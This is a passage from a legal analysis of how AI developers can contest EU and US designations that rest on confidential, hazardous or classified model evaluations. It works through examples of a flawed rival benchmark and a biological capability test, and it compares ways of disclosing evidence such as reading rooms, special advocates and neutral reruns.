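Article 7 covers the provider's reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply is limited to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or well over 30,000 words. Annexes don't count toward the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate, so a provider can attach its test logs but should keep its arguments out of them. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), an industry response to the draft, asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, and for a way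 to waive the page limit. The final text sets a shorter minimum and has no waiver.

Under Article 8, the provider can see the file only on request, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. Nothing in the regulation delays the start of the 21-day period until the provider has the documents. A sensible provider would therefore request the file the day the findings arrive, and ask for more time if the Commission is slow to supply it.

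The provider receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can see the whole file without redactions. They may not work for the provider or pass anything on to it. The Commission can send them the documents electronically or require them to read the documents at its premises. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The rule allows such moves, but it could deter young researchers, who often move between testing organizations and AI companies.

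Restricted disclosure works less well for AI models than for price lists. The engineers who built the model can best explain a strange test result, but they can see only the redacted copy. An outside expert who notices something odd in a transcript has to work out the cause without showing the engineers what they found.

Article 8 provides a partial remedy. Within a week of getting access, the outside lawyers and experts may ask the Commission for a non-confidential version of a document that the provider can read, or for permission to bring in more outside people. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, when the provider could not otherwise exercise its right to be heard. If the company that supplied the document raises an objection, the Commission decides. A week is short for this purpose because an evaluation with 1,000 tasks and ten attempts at each produces 10,000 transcripts.

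In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold all or part of a document even from the outside lawyers and experts, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defense. Another provision lets the Commission use redacted copies instead of restricted disclosure where full access would cause disproportionate delay or administrative burden. If the Commission applies this provision freely, redaction could become the normal procedure in large cases.

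The provider has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel, the AI Board or national authorities, but the Commission may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. It can therefore rely on an internal memo that supports its case and withhold one that undermines it. Test results should not count as internal documents. Under the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file, companies in competition cases can see the results of studies the Commission has commissioned, along with the terms of reference and the methodology, and a model evaluation is much the same kind of document.

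Article 9 covers companies whose secrets are in the file. The Commission can make them identify and justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted copy with a short description of what they removed. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. A company that hands over documents voluntarily is taken to agree that the Commission may disclose them under Article 8. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has one week to object. The Commission may then issue a reasoned decision and release the information no sooner than a week after notifying the company.

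CCIA Europe considered these protections too weak and the one-week period for objections too short, especially for source code. Its members have interests on both sides, since a developer that wants to see a rival's data in its own case will also want to withhold its data when the rival seeks access.

### Access before an EU designation

Neither Article 52 of the AI Act nor the product-safety rule that Article 94 applies gives a developer facing designation an express right to see the file. The developer has to rely on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which grants access subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy.

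The confidentiality rules do not bar the Commission from showing a rival's data to a few outsiders under strict terms. The AI Act's general confidentiality rule, Article 78 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code "in accordance with Union or national law," and Union law includes the Charter. A rival could object that it never agreed to restricted disclosure outside a fine case. The Commission could answer that the Charter requires it to balance the rival's interest against the developer's, and that restricted disclosure does so.

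The closest precedent is the EU's designation of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, under the Digital Markets Act. The Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, and its procedure closely resembles Article 52. A company that passes numerical thresholds notifies the Commission and may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception. ByteDance notified on July 3, 2023. According to *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), the Commission sent its preliminary view on July 26, received a reply on August 2, and designated ByteDance on September 5. The Act did not require the Commission to send a preliminary view, but Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that the Commission did so as a precaution because Article 41 of the Charter applied anyway. An AI developer can reasonably expect to receive a preliminary view and a chance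 to reply before it is designated.

ByteDance complained that the final decision relied on five facts that were not in the letter and came from online articles and blogs. The Commission answered that a letter sent so early could not include its complete assessment. ByteDance had also argued that it lacked an ecosystem of linked services like those of its larger rivals. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court accepted that the Commission had never told the company it disagreed on this point, but found the other grounds sufficient. In July 2024 the court rejected ByteDance's claim that the Commission had breached its rights of defense, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. ByteDance appealed.

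EU law is stricter when the undisclosed material is a calculation. The Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT Express after predicting the deal's effects with an econometric model. It had changed the model after sending UPS its objections. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that the Commission may not change the substance of such a model without telling the company. The Commission's decision was annulled because UPS had shown that it could have defended itself better, according to EUbusiness.

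Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run. Allowing a model ten attempts at each task instead of one, or giving it a web browser, can raise its score substantially. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission must disclose its scoring method and any later changes to it. The Commission would rather compare the case to ByteDance, where the undisclosed facts only supported a conclusion that other grounds already justified. But the UPS ruling is the more relevant precedent if the decision depends on the score.

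The EU's public-access law is unlikely to help. The day after ByteDance sued, its lawyer Bill Batchelor used that law to request communications about the designation between Commission officials and the private offices of two commissioners. The Commission found 15 documents, mostly briefing notes, and refused to release any of them, partly to protect the court case. The General Court rejected a challenge to the refusal in February 2026, more than two years after the request, according to MLex's *ByteDance’s lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges*.

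### Could the developer see a panel alert?

An alert from the scientific panel may start the process that ends in a designation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to approve the alert, which means at least 31 when all 60 seats are filled. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, and the AI Office has two weeks to act on it or close it. The regulation does not require anyone to tell the provider at any stage. Panel members sign confidentiality declarations, so the provider can't count on hearing of an alert from them.

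The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish certain opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the Union's strategic interests. It covers alerts separately, without specifying whether they count as opinions. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but its account does not mention an alert.

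If a developer asks for the panel's alert, the Commission can reply that it is an internal document and was only a tip. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, from the AI Act's explanatory text, supports this reply by describing alerts as triggers for follow-ups such as investigations. If the AI Office then ran its own tests and based the designation on them, the developer could defend itself without the alert. But if the decision adopts the panel's reasoning, the alert is part of the evidence. The Munich microscope judgment then favors disclosing at least the facts and reasons in the alert, because it required the Commission to let the university comment on the information the experts had.

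Panel members' limited access to documents gives the developer another reason to ask for the evidence. When the Commission obtains documents from a provider at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and the contributors assigned to the task may read them, usually three people at most. If an alert drew on such documents, most of the members who voted for it had not seen them. They may have had good reason to trust their colleagues' summary, but the developer would want to check it.

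### The administrative record in the United States

In the United States, a developer can get the evidence in two main ways. If the developer could lose a protected interest, the Constitution requires the agency to show it the unclassified material before deciding. A developer that sues can also obtain the administrative record, usually after the designation has taken effect.

How much the Administrative Procedure Act adds depends on the type of proceeding. If a statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing," the agency must hold a hearing close to a trial. The developer may submit evidence, rebut the agency's evidence and cross-examine witnesses where needed for full disclosure of the facts. The agency must base its decision on testimony and exhibits that both sides can see.

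Most agency decisions are informal, and the Act requires much less for them. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), a steel company complained that the federal pension insurer had ruled against it without first revealing the material behind its decision. The Supreme Court held that the Act's rules for informal decisions don't require an agency to reveal that material first. A designation under Representative Moran's bill would probably be informal, since the bill doesn't provide for a hearing beforehand.

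An agency that writes a general rule has to reveal more than this. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the Federal Communications Commission had published redacted studies of radio interference, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that the public should have had a chance to comment on the missing parts. So under the Act alone, developers could demand the studies behind a proposed benchmark threshold but not the scores that later put a particular model above it.

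Once a developer sues, the agency must produce the documents it considered, including those that weigh against its decision. The agency compiles this record itself, and courts presume it is complete unless the developer has concrete grounds for doubt. The record excludes internal deliberations, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that an agency does not have to list the deliberative documents it leaves out.

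### Trade secrets, protective orders and information requests

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information unless the law authorizes it. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison, and the employee loses their job. The Act protects both a developer's secrets and its rivals'. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the Act itself, but can use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to stop an unlawful disclosure.

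A developer that wants a rival's data can argue that the law authorizes any disclosure the Due Process Clause requires. The argument is good, but the D.C. Circuit's designation cases mostly distinguish classified from unclassified evidence. They do not settle how an agency should handle another company's trade secrets, so a cautious official may offer only a summary.

Congress has solved the problem of access to confidential evidence in trade disputes. When American manufacturers accuse foreign ones of dumping goods below a fair price, the Commerce Department collects confidential cost and price data from both sides. By law, it must release the data to the parties' representatives under an administrative protective order, and a lawyer who leaks the data can lose the right to practice before the department. Congress could copy this system, which Commerce already knows how to run, in a designation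 bill.

Without such a provision, a developer usually has to wait for a judge's protective order. American orders can be somewhat more flexible than the EU's rules on fines, which deny access to all the provider's employees. A judge may give access to an in-house lawyer who has no part in the company's competitive decisions, such as pricing or product design.

A request under the Freedom of Information Act is a poor substitute. The agency nominally has 20 working days to respond, but many requests take far longer, and a request does not suspend the designation. The agency can withhold internal deliberations, classified material and confidential business information. After *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), confidential business information clearly includes information that a company keeps private and gives to the government on a promise of secrecy, which would cover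 most rivals' test data. Documents released under the Act are also normally available to everyone, so an agency can't use it to show a document only to the developer that needs it for its defense.

### A rival's benchmark in Brussels and Washington

Suppose a company runs a competitor's new model on 200 private programming tasks and reports to the authorities that it solved 124 of them, or 62 percent. Officials treat 60 percent as the mark of the most capable models. Nobody has noticed that the company's engineers left the solutions to 14 tasks in a folder the model could open, and that the model solved all 14. Without those tasks, its score is 110 out of 186, or 59 percent.

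The transcripts reveal the mistake, because they show the model opening the files, but the summary does not. The rival wants to keep the tasks and transcripts secret because a competitor could use them to train its next model for the test.

In the Brussels example, the model is below the compute threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it on its own initiative. The AI Act has no 60 percent cutoff, and the score would be one piece of evidence under Annex XIII. The Commission sends a preliminary view that cites the 62 percent score. The developer can't reproduce the result without the tasks, so it invokes Article 41 of the Charter to request the rival's full report.

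If the Commission follows its method for fines, the developer gets a redacted report, while a lawyer and a programmer from outside the company get the full one. The programmer finds the 14 tasks and tells the Commission, but is not allowed to tell the developer. The lawyer and programmer then ask for a non-confidential version stating that the model had access to the solutions in 14 tasks. The rival has little reason to object, because that statement reveals nothing about the tasks themselves. The developer can then use it in its reply.

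The Commission might instead refuse to disclose more than the summary. The developer could then submit its results on public benchmarks and ask for independent experts to repeat the rival's test. If the Commission still designated the model based on the 62 percent, the developer could invoke the Munich judgment, because it would have had no real chance to comment on the decisive evidence.

The Commission might also accept the correction and replace the 14 tasks with 20 of its own. If the model solves 16 of these, its score becomes 126 out of 206, or 61 percent, which is above the line again. By the reasoning in the UPS case, the Commission should show the developer the new calculation and hear the developer's answer before relying on it.

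Suppose Congress has passed the Moran bill and Commerce has set the threshold at 60 percent on tests of this kind. The developer could ask for the studies behind that figure while Commerce was writing the rule. When Commerce later applies the rule to the model, the developer's claim to the evidence depends on the consequences of designation. If the developer only has to report incidents, it may have no constitutional right to see the rival's data first. If the designation also excludes it from federal contracts, *Hesai* gives it a strong claim to the unclassified evidence. Commerce might still send only the summary, for fear of violating the Trade Secrets Act, unless the rival consents to restricted disclosure.

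The developer then sues, and under a protective order its outside programmer finds the 14 tasks. The court will normally judge Commerce's decision on the record the department had at the time. If the transcripts are in that record, the developer's lawyers can point to the pages where the model opens the solutions. If Commerce never asked the rival for more than a summary, the transcripts are not in the record, and the developer may have no way to get them. It would then have to argue that Commerce relied on a number that nobody in the government had checked.

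A developer that does get the transcripts can also use the mistake to show why it should have seen them earlier. Commerce would have difficulty arguing under *Hesai* that not disclosing them was harmless, because correcting the mistake would have put the model below the threshold.

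## Contesting findings that rest on hazardous or secret tests

If the tasks in that programming test leaked, they would hurt only a rival's business. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen leaves a more dangerous record, because the questions, the model's answers and the grades together amount to part of a manual. An agency that relies on such a record can't send it to the developer's lawyers under a confidentiality agreement, but if it shows the developer nothing, nobody outside the government can find the agency's mistakes.

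### Four reasons for secrecy

An agency may withhold test evidence because it is dangerous, because it is classified, because an evaluator owns it, or because the developer could train its next model on the test questions. A remedy that works when evidence is withheld for one of these reasons can fail when it is withheld for another.

The risk from dangerous evidence depends on how many copies exist and who holds them. Punishing a leak does little good, since nobody can recall dangerous instructions once they are online. The agency can still let a few vetted specialists read the full record in a controlled location and black out the dangerous steps in everyone else's copy.

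Classification is a legal status that tracks danger only loosely. A harmless table may be classified because it reveals how an intelligence service obtained information, while dangerous questions that a private firm wrote for its own use are usually unclassified. For classified evidence, the remedies are to declassify part of it, summarize it, or find a reader with a security clearance. Under the *Hesai* line of cases, an agency may withhold classified material but must disclose the rest, so an agency holding dangerous but unclassified evidence has a reason to classify it. The 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify information on weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government owns, produced or controls it. The order also forbids them to classify anything to hide a mistake.

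If an evaluator's only objection to disclosing a test is that it owns it, the agency can usually solve the problem by restricting disclosure or by paying for the right to show the test to the developer's outside experts.

Spoiling the test is a different kind of harm, because the developer itself must not see the questions. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). All ten employees who applied for a skilled job had failed the company's aptitude tests, and their union wanted the questions and answer sheets to prepare a grievance. The company offered to give them to a psychologist of the union's choice. The Court held that the labor board should not have ordered the company to give them directly to the union, because future test-takers might then have seen the questions. An outside expert could similarly review the test for an AI developer. An agency can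 also show the developer the questions after the test, which can't change the model's existing score, and write new ones for future tests. This endangers nobody, though good new questions on virology are expensive.

Agencies should give a reason for withholding each document, rather than one reason for the whole file. A test question about growing a virus may be dangerous to disclose, and disclosure may also make it useless for future tests. Neither concern applies to a sheet that lists which numbered questions the model got right.

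Keeping test materials secret from the developer may also protect little. The developer holds the model and can get the same dangerous answers from it at any time. If the testers used the developer's servers, it may also have logs of the prompts and replies, unless an official told it to stop logging, as the European Commission may do during an evaluation. But the developer often lacks the answer key. The key deserves more protection than the model's answers, because a model that is right two times in three gives an attacker a mixture of good and bad instructions, and the key shows which are good. The value of secrecy also depends on how well the developer guards its own systems and whether it publishes its weights.

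### The least a developer must be told

In two 2013 judgments, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set a minimum for what people must be told when the evidence against them is secret. One concerned ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds. A special immigration tribunal upheld the refusal on evidence that ZZ had not seen (Murphy (2013), *European Court of Justice grapples with secret evidence in UK immigration case*). The Court of Justice ruled that national judges must limit such secrecy to what is strictly necessary, and that the person must always learn the essence of the grounds (WLR Daily, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013)). When the case returned to Britain, the Court of Appeal accepted that confidentiality could affect how officials disclosed the essence but could not excuse them from disclosing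 it (WLR Daily, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014)).

Agence Europe's *court explains reasons for refusing entry into member state* notes that the Court treated the evidence behind the grounds differently, because disclosing it can directly endanger people or expose investigators' methods. Grounds and evidence are harder to separate for a capability test. "The model poses a biological risk" is too vague for a developer to answer. "The model outscored specialists at fixing failed steps in growing a virus, by 68 percent to 60" gives the developer enough to begin a response and reveals nothing useful to an attacker. The score and the comparison are better treated as part of the grounds, and the test questions as evidence.

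The other judgment, *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi ECJ Judgment 18 July 2013* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*, concerned a Saudi businessman whose funds the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The Commission had only the committee's summary of reasons, and the European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could not disclose what it did not have. The Commission still had to give Kadi the summary, let him reply, and examine the reasons carefully and impartially in light of his reply. The Court cited its Munich microscope judgment for this duty of careful and impartial examination. The reasons had to be individual, specific and concrete.

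Once Kadi challenged his EU sanctions listing, the authority, not Kadi, had to prove whether its reasons were sound. An authority can't withhold evidence from judges on the ground that it is secret. The judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence to the person, they ignore it. If the secrecy is justified, they may order a summary for the person, and they must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it. One well-supported reason is enough to uphold the decision. The EU's General Court had annulled Kadi's listing because the Commission had not disclosed the supporting evidence. The Court of Justice rejected that reasoning but let the annulment stand because it examined each reason against Kadi and found none substantiated, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi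 II* (2013) explains.

Suppose a national intelligence service sends the Commission a one-page statement that a model can design a nerve agent, but refuses to provide the tests. The Commission may show the statement to the developer and ask for a reply. But if the developer replies with detailed test results and the service still provides nothing more, a court following *Kadi II* would probably disregard the statement. If the Commission wants a court to uphold its designation, it should therefore get the underlying tests first or run its own.

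It is less certain that *ZZ* guarantees everyone the essence of the grounds. According to Judging the Charter, a website on EU fundamental rights, the judgment applies well beyond deportation because the Court based it on the general right to a remedy. British judges were more cautious in the case of Afzaal Kiani, an immigration officer. The Home Office suspended him, withdrew his security clearance and dismissed him without giving any reason, according to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr Afzaal Kiani v Secretary of State for The Home Department*. When Kiani alleged discrimination, the Court of Appeal let the government withhold even the gist of its evidence, according to Employment Cases Update's *Kiani v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*. That ruling does not bind the EU's courts, and *Kadi II* is the closer precedent for a designation because it concerned an EU authority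 that had put one named party on a list.

American courts have not set a comparable minimum for disclosing classified evidence. The D.C. Circuit observed in *People's Mojahedin* that it had never decided whether a designation could stand if it depended critically on classified material that the group had not seen. The Ninth Circuit came closer to setting a minimum in *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012). It held that the Treasury, which had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, should have offered the charity an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a clearance read the documents, unless it had a good reason to do neither. The charity still lost its challenge to the designation because the judges found the error harmless.

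### Summaries, cleared readers and reading rooms

An unclassified summary is the easiest method and protects almost everything, because the agency chooses the words. For the same reason, it repeats any mistakes its author has failed to notice, like the rival's report of a programming score that left out the exposed solutions. In American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act sets a useful standard by letting prosecutors substitute a summary for a secret document only if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defense. To come near that standard, a summary of an AI test would need to include at least the model version, the settings, the scoring rules and the results.

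A lawyer or scientist with a security clearance can read the record itself. Nuclear licensing is the most developed American example. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to protect secrets in its hearings with "minimum impairment" of the parties' procedural rights. Under the Commission's rules, a party that introduces classified material must also give the other parties an unclassified statement of it that is as accurate and complete as possible.

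The Act also covers "safeguards information," such as details of a reactor site's defenses against sabotage. Like many AI test questions, this information is dangerous but unclassified. A party to a hearing can read it after showing a need to know and passing a background check, and can ask a hearing officer to review a refusal. Congress could create the same category for hazardous AI evaluations, which would give agencies less reason to stretch the classification rules. Access still has limits. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the commission's refusal to give a community group near California's Diablo Canyon plant a closed hearing on the effects of a terrorist attack on the plant's stored fuel. A developer defending its own business has a stronger claim than that group, which was opposing another party's license.

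Under a federal chemical-security program that lapsed in July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security sorted chemical plants into risk tiers, a kind of designation, by how much harm terrorists could do with their chemicals. Congress required a plant's vulnerability assessment to be treated in enforcement proceedings as if it were classified, although the plant's own staff had often written it. In 2011 the department found that faulty inputs to its risk model had put some plants in the wrong tier. Operators knew their own chemicals and quantities but could not see how the model used them.

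Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a developer with two weeks to answer a letter can't get a clearance in time if it has to start from scratch. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer faced this problem in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether to revoke his clearance. His lawyers had no clearance, so they had to leave the room during some testimony and never saw the investigative files that the hearing board had read beforehand. Oppenheimer already knew many of the secrets in question. In 2022 the Energy Secretary voided the revocation because the process had been flawed. An agency that tests AI models could avoid this problem by clearing a pool of independent lawyers, virologists and security researchers in advance, so that even a small developer could hire one on the day the letter arrived.

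Secure reading rooms, which control copying, work best alongside clearances, which control who sees the material. American lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have read classified files in a guarded facility near Washington, and the Commission can require a provider's outside experts to read documents at its premises. The main drawbacks for the defense are lost time and limited tools. An expert who can't take notes home or use familiar software will check fewer answers, so a reading room for AI evidence should have an offline computer on which the expert can regrade results and rerun the statistics.

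### Special advocates and closed evidence

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees secret evidence and argues for a person who isn't allowed to see it. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for the tribunal that later heard ZZ's case. After reading the secret evidence, they normally need permission to discuss the case with that person. In the United States, a 1996 law created a special court for deporting suspected terrorists, with a panel of cleared lawyers for permanent residents, but the government brought no cases there in the court's first 25 years.

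Barring a special advocate from questioning the client after seeing the secret evidence prevents an innocent question from revealing it. But the rule works poorly when only the client knows what a suspicious fact means. Kiani had a special advocate but could not give full instructions because he did not know what he was accused of. A developer's engineers would have the same difficulty. They can partly overcome it by giving the advocate, before the secret evidence arrives, a written list of likely errors, such as an old version of the model, a grader that rewards length, or answers cut off by a server fault. The advocate should also have a technical expert, because few lawyers could spot any of these errors alone.

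Judges can also read closed evidence without anyone representing the developer. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' certificates after reading classified material that the pilots had not seen. This procedure protects the evidence best, but it gives the developer the least opportunity to contest the finding. A judge can notice that an intelligence report contradicts itself, but has no practical way of knowing that a laboratory protocol would fail or that only one prompt in a thousand produced the damaging answer. A court that uses closed evidence this way should at least appoint its own expert, as US federal courts can.

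### Rerunning the test or showing part of it

A neutral expert can rerun the test without showing the developer any questions. US hazardous waste law has a simple version of this idea. An inspector who takes a chemical sample must give the plant's operator an equal portion on request, and the operator can have it analyzed elsewhere. An AI developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the agency tested. The expert would then repeat the original questions to catch errors in the run, and try new ones of similar difficulty to see whether the result holds up.

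The expert needs to be independent and have clear instructions. In late November 2026, cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess possible breaks in encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, counted 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. An Anthropic researcher announced the group and then had to explain that it did not belong to Anthropic. The group did not specify on its website how it chose cases, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. A group like this could give a court excellent advice, but a designation procedure would have to settle who appoints the expert, who pays, and what happens if the second score differs from the first.

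Agencies can also publish the scoring rules with a sample of retired questions, as examiners do with school tests. The public sample must not contain anything dangerous, so for biological tests the agency may have to show the real sample in a reading room and publish only harmless imitations. An agency that picks the sample itself can leave out its worst questions, and a random draw by a neutral party would prevent that.

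### A biological finding based on 200 questions

Suppose an agency finds that a new model gives real help toward a biological weapon. Its evidence is a test of 200 held-back questions, each describing a failed laboratory step and asking how to fix it. With its safeguards off, the model answers 136 (68 percent) correctly. Ten specialists each answered 40 of the questions and together got 240 of 400 answers (60 percent) right. The agency treats any score above the specialists' as real help.

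The developer can begin with statistical error, which requires no dangerous information. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), or 3.3 percentage points here. The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way, from 61.5 to 74.5 percent, so the model still appears to beat the specialists' average of 60. But that average also has a standard error, of about 2.4 points. Combining the two errors gives a lead of 8 points with a margin of about 8.1, so the range just includes zero.

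The developer needs more than this argument to win, because the agency has a good answer to it. Nobody should have to be 95 percent sure of a catastrophe before acting, and if the model were no better than the specialists, a lead this large would turn up only about 3 percent of the time.

The developer might find more to contest in the sheet showing which questions the model got right and wrong. Suppose the 200 questions include four on each of 50 experiments. A model that understands an experiment tends to get all four right, so the questions provide less information than 200 independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same experiment, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 1.4, and the range for the model's score widens to between 59 and 77 percent. The sheet might also help the agency, since comparing the model and the specialists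 question by question can reduce the error.

Prompting could matter more. Perhaps the testers gave the model five attempts at each question and counted it as correct if any attempt matched the answer key. A novice without the key couldn't tell which attempt to trust. If the model gets only 118 right on its first attempt, its score is 59 percent, below the specialists'. The developer needs the test settings to make this argument, but not the questions. It also has a strong claim to see any prompt that got past its safeguards, because it needs the prompt to fix the weakness.

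The developer can also challenge the human baseline. The specialists may have worked without a search engine and had only ten minutes for each question. If they would have scored 70 percent with an hour and the internet, the model's lead disappears. A more fundamental objection is that the agency compared the model with specialists, although its finding is about novices. It could have tested whether novices do better with the model than with a search engine. The agency might reply that a source better than a specialist is bound to help a novice. That is plausible for written advice, but it doesn't account for hands-on laboratory skill.

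Scoring is the hardest part to contest from outside. Suppose that, under a lenient answer key, nine of the model's answers were marked correct but would fail in a real laboratory. Marking them wrong lowers its score to 127 out of 200, or 63.5 percent. The specialists' answers also need regrading, since the same key may have raised their scores. Only someone with the questions, the answers and knowledge of virology can find these nine errors. A random sample of 20 questions has about a 62 percent chance of including at least one, and would rarely include enough to show how common the errors are.

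The table sets out what the developer could contest if the agency used each method alone.

| Method | Scoring | Human baseline | Prompting | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the results | No | If it describes the specialists' conditions | If it gives the settings | Roughly, from the totals |
| Cleared lawyer and virologist in a reading room | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without asking the engineers about odd results | Yes |
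| Special advocate without an expert | Obvious mistakes only | Yes | Points the engineers raised in advance | Simple points only |
| Closed evidence read by the judge alone | No | In general terms | In general terms | No |
| Neutral expert who reruns the test | Through the expert, if the expert regrades by hand | Only if the expert also retests people | Through the expert | Yes, especially with new questions |
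| Scoring rules, 20 sample questions and the mark sheet | The rules and the sample | Only if the agency adds the specialists' conditions | Only if it adds the settings | Yes |

In this case, it would be best to give the developer a detailed summary and the mark sheet, and to show the full record to one cleared virologist of the developer's choice. The developer's engineers could then contest three of the four points themselves, and the virologist could check the answer key in the reading room, so no dangerous question would have to leave it.

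### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a finding whose proof is secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

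Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed to reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

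No agency is known to have designated a model because of these findings, but one could under a law like Representative Moran's bill. The secrecy would not hurt Anthropic or OpenAI much, since each has its own proof. They could still dispute how much the models contributed, because the statement credits researchers who were testing models and leaves open whether a model found the weakness from a one-line request or after weeks of expert guidance.

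A third company would be in a much worse position if the agency designated its model because government testers got it to reproduce one of the attacks. The company wouldn't know which algorithm is weak, so it couldn't ask its own model to reproduce the attack. It also couldn't tell whether the result came mostly from the testers' hints. At a minimum, it would need to know how much help the testers gave, how many attempts they made and what counted as success, and it would need a cryptographer with a security clearance to read the transcripts.

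Testers can sometimes prove that a cryptographic attack works without explaining it, whereas no one can safely check a biological finding by carrying out the instructions. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a full attack is easy to verify by running code that recovers keys. A neutral expert could go further and create a new key for the testers to recover, without seeing their method. The post adds that an attack that only speeds up code-breaking is harder to check, and that even a machine-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

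Google tried another way of proving a secret result in March 2026. Its researchers had designed more efficient quantum circuits (the sequences of operations a quantum computer runs) for breaking a common type of encryption. They withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the details behind it (Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's software to forge a proof that it had a better result than Google's (Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026)). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood. A court that accepted such a proof would still need someone to inspect the software.

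Others reproduced and improved the secret circuits within about two months, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, wrote that the team had not expected the secret to last the year.

### How much secrecy is worth its cost

Even brief secrecy can be valuable, because defenders may need only a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and each month that attackers don't know where to look makes that easier. A small disclosure can also give the rest away. Gidney compares secrets to lies, since keeping one means keeping others, and the name of the weak algorithm alone might show a skilled attacker, or an attacker's AI model, where to search. There may be no equivalent of newer encryption for pathogens, so the case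 for secrecy there is stronger and lasts longer. Each additional reader, however careful, adds some risk of a leak.

The argument against secrecy is that outsiders catch mistakes and exaggerations that insiders miss, as happened during the same weeks. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers separate findings about lattices, the mathematics behind the newer encryption standards, and it published them on November 30. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the review group found no practical break of deployed standards. Rumors had spread for two weeks, including false claims that the widely used RSA system had been broken, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Once the papers were public, independent experts could explain how impractical the attack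 was.

Nobody could do the same for the withheld findings. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026)) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. A developer facing a designation on the same evidence would know little more than those experts and would have a deadline to reply.

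The security argument is convincing for attack methods, answer keys and working protocols. It is weak for scores, settings, scoring rules and the conditions of a human baseline, which rarely help an attacker and which a developer needs for most of its objections. An agency that also withholds those should have to explain what harm disclosing each would do.

It should also set a date for reviewing the secrecy. Once defenders have replaced the weak encryption, or the agency has retired a set of questions that was secret only to keep the test fresh, the developer can safely see the withheld evidence and should be able to reopen the designation. Because the AI Act allows reassessment only for new reasons, a provider would be wise to ask the Commission to state in the designation that it will treat later disclosure as a new reason.

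## What the reasons for a designation must contain

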